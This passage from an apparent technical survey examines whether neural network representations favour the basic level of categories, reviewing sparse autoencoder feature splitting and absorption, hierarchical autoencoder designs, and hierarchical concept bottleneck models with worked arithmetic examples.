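A more useful measure would compare the separation between sibling categories with the spread inside each one. The eight items from the category utility example can illustrate this, with their features as coordinates and many pictures of each item. In this illustration, two pictures of the same item, such as two terriers, have an average squared distance of 1, and this variation adds 1 to every other distance. A terrier and a spaniel differ in two features, so the average squared distance between their pictures is 3. It is 11 between a dog and a bird,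 and 13 between an animal and a vehicle. Two pictures of dogs show the same breed half the time, so the average within "dog" is 2.

| Level | Between siblings | Within a category | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superordinate | 13 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| Basic | 11 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Subordinate | 3 | 1 | 3.0 |

The ratio peaks clearly at the basic level. If each basic category had one feature of its own instead of four, the ratios would be 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0, and the peak would move to the subordinate level. In both versions, however, each category's average is exactly its parent's average plus a perpendicular step, so the geometry would look the same whether or not the data had a basic level.

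The ratio also depends on individual variation. If two pictures of the same item were less than about 0.29 apart, the subordinate level would have the highest ratio even with four features per basic category. Training a classifier on dog breeds reduces this variation, and neural collapse reduces it almost to zero. The ratio would then be highest at whatever level the training labels used. A researcher could not compute the ratio from the output layer alone, which has a single vector for the word "terrier", and would need activations for many pictures or sentences about each category.

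Researchers have measured both parts of the ratio in networks, but not to compare levels. *Learning-induced categorical perception in a neural network model* (2018) tracks how categories at one level move apart and contract as a network learns. *Are Face and Object Recognition Independent?* (2016) measures distances between and within groups in networks with different amounts of experience. The more experienced networks spread individual objects farther apart, which makes subordinate classification easier and resembles the effect of expertise in people. A search found no study that reports the ratio at all three levels in the same network.

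## How sparse autoencoders divide concepts into broad and narrow features

Park and colleagues took their categories from WordNet and then looked for them in a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder instead learns its own dictionary of features from the activations alone, and researchers work out afterwards what each feature responds to. How general the features are depends heavily on two settings the researcher chooses, the size of the dictionary and the strength of the sparsity penalty. The features therefore may not show whether the network itself favours one level of generality.

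### The method and its two settings

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. In a sparse autoencoder, an encoder turns the activations x into a list of feature strengths f, and a decoder turns that list back into an estimate of x:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ sets negative values to zero, so most features are off for any given input. A feature fires when its strength is above zero. Each feature has its own decoder vector, and the estimate is the sum of the firing features' vectors, multiplied by their strengths, plus a constant. (A feature here is an entry in the learned dictionary, not an attribute such as wings.)

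Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the usual training loss as

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

with an extra term in some designs to revive features that never fire. The first part is the reconstruction error. S(f) measures how much is firing, often as the sum of the strengths, and λ sets the price. Top-k autoencoders have no such penalty and simply keep the k strongest features for each input.

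The eight items from the category utility example show how dictionary size affects the level of the features. Suppose an autoencoder without constant terms can fire only one feature per item. Each item has six attributes, so its squared error is 6 if no feature fires. The best dictionaries of three sizes are as follows.

| Features in the dictionary | What they stand for | Squared error per item |
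|---|---|---|
| 2 | Animals, vehicles | 2.75 |
| 4 | Dogs, birds, cars, boats | 0.5 |
| 8 | Terriers, spaniels and so on | 0 |

Feature splitting occurs when several narrower features in a larger dictionary replace a broad feature from a smaller one. Trenton Bricken and colleagues described it in 2023. One of their features responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, three features replaced it: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text.

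The sparsity penalty also favours narrow features. A dictionary with features for all three levels could describe a terrier as animal plus dog plus terrier. If every decoder vector has length 1, the three strengths add up to 4, while a single "terrier" feature describes the same item perfectly with a strength of 2.45. The penalty is therefore lower for a dictionary with no "animal" or "dog" feature.

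Splitting does not always mislead people. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an autoencoder with two features for words that start with L, one for the capital letter and one for the lowercase. Someone who finds both can still recognize every such word. The same paper describes a less visible problem, in which the broad feature remains but fails to activate on some of the words it should cover.

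### Why the "animal" feature goes silent on dogs

Real dictionaries are too small to give every narrow category its own feature. Common categories may get their own features while a broad feature covers the rest. Chanin and colleagues call the result feature absorption, meaning that a broad feature fails to fire on some of its cases because a narrower feature fires instead.

To see why training produces this division, let **a** and **d** be perpendicular directions of length 1. The model's activations are **a** for animals other than dogs and **a** + **d** for dogs, because every dog is an animal. Out of 100 inputs, 20 are about dogs, 30 are about other animals and 50 are about neither. The autoencoder can use two features to represent these activations.

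| Solution | Other animals | Dogs | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | "Animal" fires at 1 | "Animal" and "dog" each fire at 1 | 30 + 40 = 70 |
| Absorption | "Animal" fires at 1 | Only "dog" fires, at 1 | 30 + 20 = 50 |

Both solutions reconstruct every input perfectly. In the second, the "dog" feature's decoder vector is **a** + **d**, so it supplies the animal part as well. For the "animal" feature, the encoder computes the dot product of the input with **a** − **d**, which is 1 for a cat and 1 − 1 = 0 for a dog, so the feature stays off for dogs.

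Chanin and colleagues prove this for every degree of absorption δ between 0 and 1. The "animal" encoder vector is **a** − δ**d**, and the "dog" decoder vector is **d** + δ**a**. On a dog, the two features fire at 1 − δ and 1, and the estimate is always exactly **a** + **d**. The average sparsity cost is

p(dog) × (2 − δ) + p(other animal)

which falls steadily as δ rises. In this idealized case, any penalty above zero therefore favours full absorption.

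In the proof, the "dog" decoder vector can be longer than 1, but many autoencoders fix all decoder vectors at that length. With this constraint, the "dog" feature has to fire at √2, or about 1.41, to supply both parts. The total strength is then 58 instead of 50, still well below 70.

An auditor might rely on the "animal" feature to tell when a model is dealing with animals. The usual check is to read the inputs on which the feature fires most strongly, which would all be about animals. But the feature would miss 20 of the 50 animal inputs, all of them about dogs. If the auditor switched the feature off to test whether the model's answers about dogs depend on dogs being animals, the answers would not change, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that there is no such dependence.

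The gaps are also likely to affect common kinds most, because the saving from absorption is proportional to p(dog). Chanin and colleagues worry particularly about features for bias or deceptive behaviour. A "deception" feature that did not activate on one common form of deception would give false reassurance about that form.

Absorption can also be partial. Chanin and colleagues ran a simulation with four known directions, which the autoencoder recovered perfectly when they appeared independently. When a narrower direction appeared only with a broader one, the broader feature stopped firing on cases with both. When the strength of the broader direction varied a little, its feature fired on those cases at about 0.22 instead of 1, and not at all when the direction was weak. Even when the narrower direction appeared without the broader one 5 percent of the time, the broader feature fired at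 only 0.67 on cases with both.

### Measuring absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in real models using spelling, because every word has a definite first letter. "Starts with S" is the broad category, and a single word such as "short" is a narrow case. They trained a simple classifier, or probe, to predict the first letter from Gemma 2 2B's activations, and compared it with features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for that model.

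One feature in the third layer seemed to stand for "starts with S", but it did not fire on "short". A feature that responds to variants of "short" fired instead. Its decoder vector pointed about a fifth as much in the probe's "S" direction as the first feature's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "S". Switching it off damaged the model's spelling of "short" far more than switching off any other feature did. Switching it off had no significant effect when the "S" direction was first removed from its vector, so the "short" feature was carrying the information about the word's first letter.

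They turned this test into a rate, dividing the number of words with absorption by the number the probe classifies correctly. A word counts only if

- all the main features for its letter are silent,
- one other feature has a clearly larger effect on the spelling than any other, and
- that feature's vector points at least slightly in the probe's direction.

This rule misses partial absorption and cases where absorption is spread across several features, so it probably underestimates absorption. It also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has moved information about the letter to a later position in the text.

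Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. Changing the penalty reduced one kind of error but increased another. When few features fired, the letter features were usually right but missed many words, and when many fired, they missed fewer words but gave more false alarms. No autoencoder did as well as the probe. These results concern spelling categories, which are not much like "animal", but the derivation requires only that a narrow case always comes with a broad one.

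### When the narrow features disappear instead

A strong enough penalty can have the opposite effect, with one broad feature replacing several narrow ones. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calculates when the broad feature gives a lower loss than the narrow ones, and calls this loss of narrow features absorption too.

In their model, an input contains k members of a family at once, such as several fruits. Each member's vector is the family's vector plus a perpendicular step of length α. With one feature per member, the reconstruction is perfect and the penalty is λk, where λ is now the price of each firing feature. With a single "fruit" feature, the penalty is only λ, but the error is α²k because the steps are missing. The broad feature is cheaper when

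λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

For a step of 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 with two fruits and 0.33 with four. With one fruit there is no threshold, because one feature fires in either solution and the broad one has a larger error. Zhang and Yuan's team state that their formula does not predict the kind of absorption that Chanin and colleagues measured, which needs no threshold in the idealized case. Together, the two derivations imply that, for the same model activations, a weak penalty can stop the broad feature from firing and a strong one can remove the narrow features.

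The evidence for the threshold is strongest in simulations. Comparing the two costs directly put the threshold within 5.3 percent of the prediction in all 30 simulated settings, although this mostly confirms the algebra. Of 16 top-k autoencoders trained on simulated data, 12 came close to the prediction.

The first test on a real model, Pythia with 160 million parameters, failed. The team had registered in advance that a correlation across WordNet families should be −0.6 or lower, but found +0.41, largely because of differences in family size. They then developed another measure, which compares how well the dictionary's vectors match a family's direction with how well they match its members' directions. They finalized this measure before applying it to new families and found correlations of −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11, although the family's direction was defined differently in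 the two layers.

Random groupings did not reproduce these correlations, which suggests that the dictionary reflects real families. The correlations do not show which level the model uses. When Zhang, Yuan and colleagues added a broad direction to the model's activations, the model's preference for the correct broad category rose by 0.0523, and adding a narrow direction raised it by the same amount.

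### No final set of units

Researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the true list of a model's features. Leask and colleagues call such a list canonical if it is unique, complete and made of units that cannot be divided further. They tested whether dictionaries are complete and whether their units can be divided.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether autoencoders find a complete set of features. It uses eight autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries that double in size from 768 features to 98,304. Its method, called stitching, adds features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the smaller dictionary already had a similar feature, the addition usually made the reconstruction worse, because the same information was counted twice. If it had nothing similar, the reconstruction usually improved.

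Of the 1,536 features in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smaller one, including a feature that responds to the phrase "make sure". So the larger dictionary both divided the smaller one's categories more finely and covered things the smaller one had left out.

The reconstruction error fell with every doubling in size, from 2.72 to 1.14, while the average number of firing features stayed between 35 and 44. The improvement shrank from 0.50 at the first doubling to 0.07 at the last, but no size was an obvious stopping point.

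Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder vectors of the first to test whether the features can be divided. The second autoencoder had 2,304 features and used about four to describe each of the 49,152 vectors. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the correct feature from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

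Combining concepts into a single feature reduces the number of features that fire at once, as absorption does. With three colours and three shapes, six features can describe every coloured shape, but two have to fire each time. A larger dictionary has room for nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square", so only one has to fire.

The second experiment's evidence against indivisible units is weaker than the first's evidence against completeness. The parts explained only 55 percent of the variance in the vectors. Absorption would also make a "dog" feature divisible into "animal" and a remainder, even if the model treated dogs as a single unit. Leask and colleagues studied two language models and no very large dictionaries. They do not claim that canonical units are impossible, and they recommend choosing a dictionary size that suits the task.

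### Autoencoders that keep several levels

If no single size is right, one response is to train several sizes at once. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, do this within one dictionary, named after Russian nesting dolls. They put the features in a fixed order and require several prefixes of the list to reconstruct the input on their own. With prefix lengths m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ, the reconstruction part of the loss is

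Σᵢ ‖x − x̂(first mᵢ features)‖²

If the first prefix contains "animal" but not "dog", its squared error on a dog, whose activations are **a** + **d**, is 1 when "animal" fires and 2 when it does not. The extra error can outweigh the gain in sparsity from leaving "animal" off. In the researchers' simulation, the ordinary autoencoder's broad feature stopped firing whenever a narrower one fired, and the Matryoshka version avoided this.

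*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarizes results on Gemma 2 2B from SAEBench, a standard set of tests. Matryoshka autoencoders had substantially less absorption and splitting than other designs, with competitive reconstruction, but did not eliminate either problem. One reason may be that the protection works only between prefixes. If "animal" and "dog" both belong to the first prefix, the original incentive returns. The researcher also still chooses the number and length of the prefixes, which determine how many levels there are and how broad each can be.

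Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build two levels into the network. Each top-level feature has its own small autoencoder with 16 or 64 subfeatures. When "dog" fires, its small autoencoder can add one subfeature, such as "corgi", which cannot fire when "dog" is off. The final estimate is the sum of the broad vectors and the narrower corrections, following Park and colleagues' account of a child category as its parent plus an offset. An extra loss term, with a weight of 0.1, trains the top level to reconstruct the input by itself.

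They trained this design on a billion activation vectors from Gemma 2 2B. It had less absorption on the first-letter test than an ordinary top-k autoencoder, and absorption grew more slowly as the dictionary got larger. It also duplicated fewer features across languages. The English and French versions of a sentence shared an average of 3.8 of their eight strongest features, compared with 3.1 for the ordinary design. For English and German, the figures were 3.3 and 2.5.

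The remaining absorption is understandable because nothing prevents it between two top-level features. Each top-level feature can have only one active subfeature at a time. The learned pairs are not always broader and narrower categories. For example, one top-level feature for the San Francisco Bay Area had a subfeature for Stanford, which is part of the Bay Area rather than a kind of it. Muchane and colleagues add that some narrower features are hard to interpret and that reconstruction is still far from perfect.

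*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) changes the encoder so that it chooses features one at a time, using matching pursuit. The encoder chooses the feature that best matches the activations, subtracts its contribution, and then chooses the best match for what is left. The remainder is always perpendicular to the feature just chosen, so the method suits hierarchies in which narrower features are perpendicular to broader ones. For example, suppose a dog's activations are (2, 1), where the first number is the animal part and the second is the dog part. The encoder chooses "animal" first, which leaves (0, 1), and then chooses "dog".

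Costa and colleagues tested the method on a simulated hierarchy of 20 concepts. Eleven were at the top level, and three of those had three children each. Two ordinary designs absorbed the parents. The Matryoshka design kept the levels apart but pushed the vectors of sibling concepts in opposing directions, which did not match the data. Only matching pursuit recovered both the levels and the relations between siblings, and it too failed when siblings were very similar.

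The advantage did not carry over to a language model. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs on GPT-2 Small. Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but did significantly worse than an ordinary top-k autoencoder on both absorption and splitting. This may be because the method does not rule out combined features. If the dictionary contains a vector in the direction (2, 1), that vector matches the dog better than "animal" does, so the encoder selects it first, which leaves nothing to encode. Costa and colleagues say they did not intend the method as a superior design, and they note that choosing one feature at a time may not give the best overall set.

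Cao and colleagues' own design arranges the features in a tree with two or four levels. A feature can fire only if its parent does, and at each level, the features at that level and above must together reconstruct the input. Unlike in Muchane and colleagues' design, the tree can change during training, as the program periodically moves unused features to parents that fire often or leave large errors. In one test of the four-level version, this reduced the share of unused features in the third level from 8 percent to almost zero.

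Cao and colleagues also show that a broad feature can fire alongside a narrow one without being its parent. Earlier work looked for pairs in which the broad feature fires nearly every time the narrow one does. By that rule, a feature for times such as "today" and "morning" was the parent of one for "Republican" and "Democrat", because it fired weakly on those words. A feature that fires on 20 percent of all words can count as the parent of almost any other feature. Cao and colleagues therefore also require both features' vectors to be among the five that best match a probe for the narrower concept.

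More pairs met both conditions in their tree than in the other designs. On absorption and splitting, the tree did about as well as Matryoshka autoencoders with 24,576 features and better with about 6,000. But some of its pairs still fail the second condition, and Cao and colleagues report more unused features than in other designs. The tree also allows each feature only one parent, although a dog is both a mammal and a pet. If "dog" is under "mammal", then "mammal" must fire on dogs, but "pet" can still fail to fire.

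### Why the features need not be at the basic level

None of these studies classifies its features as superordinate, basic or subordinate, so they don't show whether features cluster at the basic level, the one people favour. The autoencoder's training loss gives no particular reason to expect that they do.

In one special case, the best feature for the eight items would be at the basic level. If the autoencoder had a single on-or-off feature and a constant fixed at the average of all the items, the reduction in squared error would equal the category utility of the feature's category. If training could also adjust the constant, the reductions would be 1.63, 1.29 and 0.63, from the broadest level to the narrowest, and "animal" or "vehicle" would be best.

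When a sparse autoencoder has room for a whole set of features, it learns the narrowest ones, as a person might if learning new words took no effort. The sparsity penalty applies only to features that fire, so a large dictionary doesn't increase the penalty as long as each input activates few features. The researcher limits the number of features by setting the dictionary size.

The positions of examples in activation space also limit which concepts features can pick out. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of examples and ask when features can pick out exactly that set. In the common type of encoder that sets negative values to zero, each feature fires on one side of a flat boundary. The region where several features all fire is therefore convex, meaning that it contains every point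 on a straight line between any two of its points. If a wolf's activations lay directly between those of two dogs, any such region that contained both dogs would also contain the wolf. Adding more features would not help, so splitting cannot always separate a narrow category from the rest of its parent. Whether it can depends on where the examples lie, not on which level of category people find natural.

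A proper test would need to assign features to the three levels in dictionaries of several sizes, since a single size could favour the basic level by accident. It would also need to distinguish features for categories from features for words. A feature that fires only on the word "dog" may exist because the word is common in the training text. A feature for the category should also fire on "puppy", "hound" and a description of a terrier that never uses the word "dog".

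## Concept bottleneck models that explain at more than one level

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first scores human-readable concepts, such as "black wings", and then predicts the class from those scores alone. Its concepts have names from the start, whereas researchers have to interpret a sparse autoencoder's features afterwards. Whoever builds the model has to decide in advance how broad the concepts should be.

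Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for modern networks. Their model computes

ŷ = f(g(x))

where g turns a picture x into a list of concept scores and f turns the scores into a prediction ŷ. To identify 200 species of birds, they used 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. The second step was a single layer of weights, so a user can see how much each attribute contributed to the answer. The user can also correct a concept, for example by switching on a striped breast that the model missed, and f then recalculates the species. The best version identified 80.1 percent of the birds, compared with 82.5 percent for a standard network.

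Koh and colleagues needed concept labels for their training pictures. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues removed this requirement in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023). They had the language model GPT-3 write the list of concepts, used CLIP to measure how well each concept matched each picture, and trained g to reproduce CLIP's pattern of matches. Their ImageNet model had 4,505 concepts, and each class used about 25 to 35 of them. It classified 71.95 percent of the pictures correctly, compared with 76.13 percent for the original network.

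This list is flat, so it does not record which concepts are broader than others. It also mixes levels, because the researchers asked GPT-3 for each class's most important features, the things often seen around it, and its superclasses. For "terrier", the answers might be "a wiry coat", "a leash" and "animal". A filter removes concepts too similar to a class name, such as "terrier" itself, but broader words can remain.

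Nothing in such a model prevents it from giving the same picture a high score for "dog" and a low one for "animal". A flat explanation also hides what each concept contributes. "Animal" helps rule out ferries and "a wiry coat" helps rule out spaniels, but the user sees them as two reasons of the same kind.

### Two lists of concepts and two classifiers

One way to separate the levels is to give broad categories their own concepts. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Abstract Categories Be Represented by Shared Features in Concept Bottleneck Models?*, tested whether a label-free model could learn basic-level categories from visible features that their members share. They used four basic-level categories covering 12 ImageNet classes and reported high accuracy. Judging by the Berkeley attribute lists, this approach should work best at the basic level. High accuracy is also easier to reach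 when there are only four categories.

Some of the same researchers then built HIL-CBM, a model with two levels. In *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) cite Rosch's work on the basic level. They argue that an explanation is more natural if it first establishes that something is a bird and then gives reasons for calling it a chickadee.

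HIL-CBM has an upper layer of general concepts, such as "has four legs", and a lower layer of specific ones, such as "black and white fur". Each layer has its own classifier. For one picture, the upper classifier might predict "dog" and the lower one "Tibetan mastiff", each with its own list of reasons. Xie and colleagues left out the class "animal" because its typical features, such as being alive and breathing, are hard to see in a picture. They left out "canine" partly because unfamiliar names might not help users.

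For ImageNet, the lower layer was meant to hold specific concepts but could contain broad categories too. To keep the comparison with the label-free model fair, the researchers took the layer's candidate concepts from that model's lists, and GPT-3 had written the ImageNet list partly by naming superclasses.

Training starts with the concept layers, which learn to follow CLIP's scores as in the label-free model. A visual consistency loss links the two layers. It is the mean squared difference between two maps, one for each layer, of the parts of the picture that most affect the concept scores. If the upper layer relies on the part of the picture that shows the dog, the lower layer should too. This requires no table of which narrow concepts belong to which broad ones, but it aligns only the parts of the picture that the layers use, so the two layers could still assign conflicting concepts to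 the same part.

The classifiers train separately at first and then together, with a tree-path loss. This loss puts the classes from both levels in one list and converts their scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For a picture of a terrier, the loss is, apart from constants,

−ln p(terrier) − ln p(dog)

The loss is 1.39 when "dog" and "terrier" each have a probability of 0.5. If the upper classifier favours "cat" and gives "dog" only 0.05, the loss rises to 3.69. If the lower classifier also favours a breed of cat and gives "terrier" only 0.05, the loss rises to 5.99, although the two answers now agree. The loss therefore rewards correct answers at both levels, and agreement is a by-product.

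With the joint training, the two classifiers agreed on 84.40 percent of ImageNet pictures, up from 80.75 percent, but they still contradicted each other on about one picture in six. For birds, agreement rose from 87.51 to 89.64 percent.

The upper classifier is also less accurate than the lower one at identifying the broad category. It chose the right category for 81.50 percent of ImageNet pictures, while the lower classifier's answer belonged to the right category for 87.77 percent. A user who wants to know whether a picture shows a dog would do better to look up which broad category the lower classifier's answer belongs to. Similarly, CLIP found felines more reliably without the word "feline".

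### Where the extra accuracy comes from

Xie and colleagues tested the model on tiny images (CIFAR-100), birds, scenes (Places365) and ImageNet. The table gives the accuracy on the narrow classes.

| Model | CIFAR-100 | Birds | Scenes | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free, one level | 65.13% | 74.31% | 43.68% | 71.95% |
| Two levels, not linked | 68.83% | 73.90% | 45.41% | 72.03% |
| Visual loss only | 69.23% | 74.80% | 44.09% | 72.74% |
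| Joint training with tree-path loss only | 69.12% | 74.75% | 46.35% | 74.90% |
| Full HIL-CBM | 69.50% | 75.35% | 47.59% | 75.54% |

The full model did better than the label-free one on all four. Its lead over the best earlier concept bottleneck model on ImageNet was much smaller, at 0.22 points.

HIL-CBM also has more concepts than the flat model, because its upper layer adds 366 for ImageNet and 559 for birds. To test whether the extra concepts explained the gain, the researchers gave the flat model the same total number of concepts as HIL-CBM. The flat model's accuracy rose only from 71.95 to 72.09 percent on ImageNet and from 74.31 to 74.39 percent on birds. The researchers conclude that HIL-CBM's gain comes from its hierarchical structure.

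The second row of the table does not fit that conclusion well. With two unlinked levels, the model scored 72.03 percent on ImageNet, no better than the enlarged flat model. Most of the gain appeared with joint training, which readjusts the weights retained from the first stage without the penalty that had kept them small. This alone could raise accuracy. The enlarged flat model was an ordinary label-free model with no second stage, so the control rules out the number of concepts as the explanation, but not the additional training. On CIFAR-100, 3.7 of the 4.4 points appeared before anything linked the levels, so other differences between the two models probably account for most of that gain.

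### What the raters compared

The claim that explanations at two levels are easier to understand rests on a user study. Fifty people recruited online rated explanations of 35 ImageNet pictures from 1 to 5. HIL-CBM averaged 3.39 for how much the explanation helped them understand why the model chose the correct class, and the label-free model averaged 2.85. For how accurate they found the explanation, the averages were 3.38 and 2.84. About half of HIL-CBM's ratings for understanding were 4 or 5, compared with a third of the label-free model's.

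This is a moderate difference, about 0.4 standard deviations, and it could have several causes. Raters may have liked the second label in HIL-CBM's explanations, the second set of reasons, or the upper concepts, which came from GPT-4 rather than GPT-3. To test the effect of the basic level itself, the study would have needed another two-level model with, say, "animal" or "hunting dog" in place of "dog".

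People can also like an explanation without making better decisions. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) measured decisions in two studies with 705 participants. People judged whether emails were fraudulent, or which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Some had help from a concept bottleneck model with a flat list of six concepts. The model was right about eight of the ten items each person saw.

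| Help from the model | Emails judged correctly | Sparrows identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The same, with concepts users could change | 83% | 83% |

Overall, showing people concepts, whether or not they could change them, was not significantly better than showing only the answer. Concepts did help with emails that the model misjudged, where people were right 68 percent of the time with concepts they could not change and 55 percent with only the answer. For sparrows, people who changed at least one concept were right 86 percent of the time, significantly more than the 79 percent for those who saw only the answer, but they may have been more motivated. One level of concepts thus had a modest effect on decisions, and it is unknown whether a second level would add to it.

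### Whether the upper level is the basic level

GPT-4 chose HIL-CBM's upper categories for ImageNet, birds and scenes. Its instruction was to group the classes "into one level of higher categories", with no mention of what people call things.

For ImageNet, GPT-4 produced 61 groups, far fewer than the 308 basic-level categories of Wang and Cottrell, so many of its groups must be broader than the basic level. For birds, it produced 70 groups of species, all narrower than the basic-level category "bird". CIFAR-100 comes with its own 20 broad groups, such as household furniture. These groups are superordinate, and many of the narrow classes, such as "chair", are basic.

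The upper level is sometimes above the basic level, sometimes at it ("dog") and sometimes below it. The full model beat the flat one on every dataset, so there is no reason to attribute the improvement to the basic level in particular.

The groups could be checked with little effort. *Is it a Fruit, an Apple or a Granny Smith?* (2019) describes a program that predicts whether a concept in a hierarchy is basic-level from properties of its name, its position in the hierarchy and how often people use it. The program is accurate within a single subject area and slightly less accurate across several.

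### Finding narrower concepts without labels

HIL-CBM needs a list of concepts at both levels before training. *Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) starts with labels for broad concepts only and searches for narrower ones inside a trained model. The model represents each concept with a vector of 16 numbers instead of a single score, so the vector for "contains fruit" can also carry information about which fruit. A two-level sparse autoencoder, inspired by Muchane and colleagues' design, then extracts features from these vectors. One feature might respond to apples, and one of its subfeatures to red apples. A final model trains on both the original labels and the discovered ones.

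The main test was to identify the recipe from the ingredients in computer-generated pictures of kitchens. The concepts "fruit", "apple" and "red apple" correspond to the superordinate, basic and subordinate levels, so this is one of the few designs that cover all three.

The researchers held back the labels for ingredients and varieties and used them to match and score the discovered concepts. The score is the probability that a random picture with the concept gets a higher value than a random picture without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for varieties, which suggests that the basic level has no special advantage. Both averages include only the concepts that matched a held-back label reasonably well.

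The final model correctly identified 58 percent of the recipes, compared with 57 percent for an earlier version that discovers concepts at only one level and 63 percent for an ordinary network. Users can correct a concept at any level, and marking an apple as present in a picture can also mark fruit as present. But correcting some of the discovered concepts made the predictions worse, particularly for the kitchen pictures. Hill and colleagues suspect that errors or biases in the autoencoder's labels are the cause.

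In *Multi-Granularity Concept Whitening for Neural Network Interpretability*, Barton, Le and colleagues also allow for concepts without names. They whiten the activations of one layer and rotate them so that each named concept has its own axis. They group the axes under broader concepts and give each group at least one free axis for an unnamed concept. If a training picture has only the broad label, the method strengthens the picture's link with whichever axis in the group already responds to it most. The classifier can still use everything in the layer, so the model is not a bottleneck.

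In one test, the group for nape colour had axes for black, green, red and white, plus one free axis. The training pictures included birds with blue napes, but none had a label for blue. The free axis came to respond to birds that shared a nape colour not covered by the named axes. The green axis worked less well, because it also responded to birds in front of green leaves.

The axes for 36 bird concepts averaged 0.82 on the same kind of score that Hill and colleagues used, compared with 0.77 for a concept bottleneck model. Most versions of the network lost less than two points of classification accuracy.

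Grouping helped more with birds, where the groups were mostly body parts, than with superordinate categories such as animals and food. Narrow bird concepts from different groups can look alike, such as a red nape and a red throat, and the method clearly outperformed whitening without groups on this hierarchy. With the superordinate categories, the advantage mostly disappeared in the deeper layers, where plain whitening already separated the concepts well.

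### Making the levels agree

HIL-CBM's training encourages its two levels to agree but does not require it. In *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026) try to build agreement into the geometry of the space that represents the concepts. They use a vision-language model that places pictures and words in hyperbolic space, where the room grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of branches grows in a tree. Broad concepts lie near the centre. Each concept has a cone that opens outwards and should contain its narrower concepts and the pictures it applies to.

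With the researchers' settings, the angle between the axis of a cone and its edge is

ω = arcsin(0.253 / r)

where r increases with the concept's distance from the centre. A broad concept with r = 0.27 has a cone of about 70 degrees on each side of the axis, and a narrower one with r = 0.5 has about 30 degrees. The concept's score for a picture is

a = max(0, η − φ/ω)

where φ is the angle between the picture and the axis, and η controls how strict the test is. With η = 1.2, a picture 15 degrees from the axis of the narrower cone scores 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. When a user switches a concept off, the model also switches off the concepts inside its cone, so rejecting "animal" should also reject "dog".

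Uyterlinde and colleagues measured consistency as the share of active narrow concepts whose broader concept was also active. They compared their model with a flat one set to activate the same number of concepts on average. Their measure applies to the concepts inside the model, unlike the hierarchical consistency of vision-language models, which applies to the models' answers.

| η | Scenes: flat | Scenes: hyperbolic | ImageNet: flat | ImageNet: hyperbolic |
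|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 63% | 84% | 59% | 75% |
| 1.4 | 43% | 54% | 42% | 63% |
| 1.3 | 21% | 33% | 28% | 51% |
| 1.2 | 8% | 17% | 16% | 33% |

The hyperbolic model was more consistent at every setting. The cones seem to be responsible, because replacing them with ordinary similarity scores in the same vision-language model roughly halved the consistency. But at the strictest setting, two thirds of the active narrow concepts on ImageNet lacked their broader concept, which contradicts the researchers' description of the scores as "hierarchically consistent by construction". The cones are learned in training, so they only approximately contain what they should.

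The hyperbolic geometry helped accuracy most when explanations had to be short. With a limit of ten concepts, the hyperbolic model classified 34.6 percent of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 15.5 percent for a flat model built on the same vision-language model. Without that limit, their best accuracies were almost equal (58.1 and 57.9 percent).

Before training the classifier, the researchers removed roughly the broadest fifth of the concepts because these applied to too many pictures to be useful. They also acknowledge that their approach suits birds less well, since telling species apart depends on features such as "spotted wing" rather than on broader and narrower kinds. Many concepts in these models probably also describe features rather than name categories. Only 101 of the 613 concepts for CIFAR-100 appear in WordNet, which suggests that most of them are descriptions. A description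 such as "spotted wing" has no obvious place among superordinate, basic and subordinate categories.

Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, arrange the classes in a tree instead of the concepts. They group classes whose pictures have similar CLIP activations and ask a language model to name the groups. Each branching point has its own short list of concepts for choosing between its branches. In one example, the probability of "cat" is, apart from a final adjustment,

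p(animal) × p(domesticated | animal) × p(cat | domesticated)

The probability of "cat" is therefore part of the probability of "animal". The model's answer can still belong to the less probable category. Suppose the model gives "animal" 0.6, split evenly among three animals, and "vehicle" 0.4, nine tenths of which goes to "truck". Each animal then gets 0.2 and "truck" gets 0.36, so the model answers "truck" even though it gave "animal" a higher probability than "vehicle".

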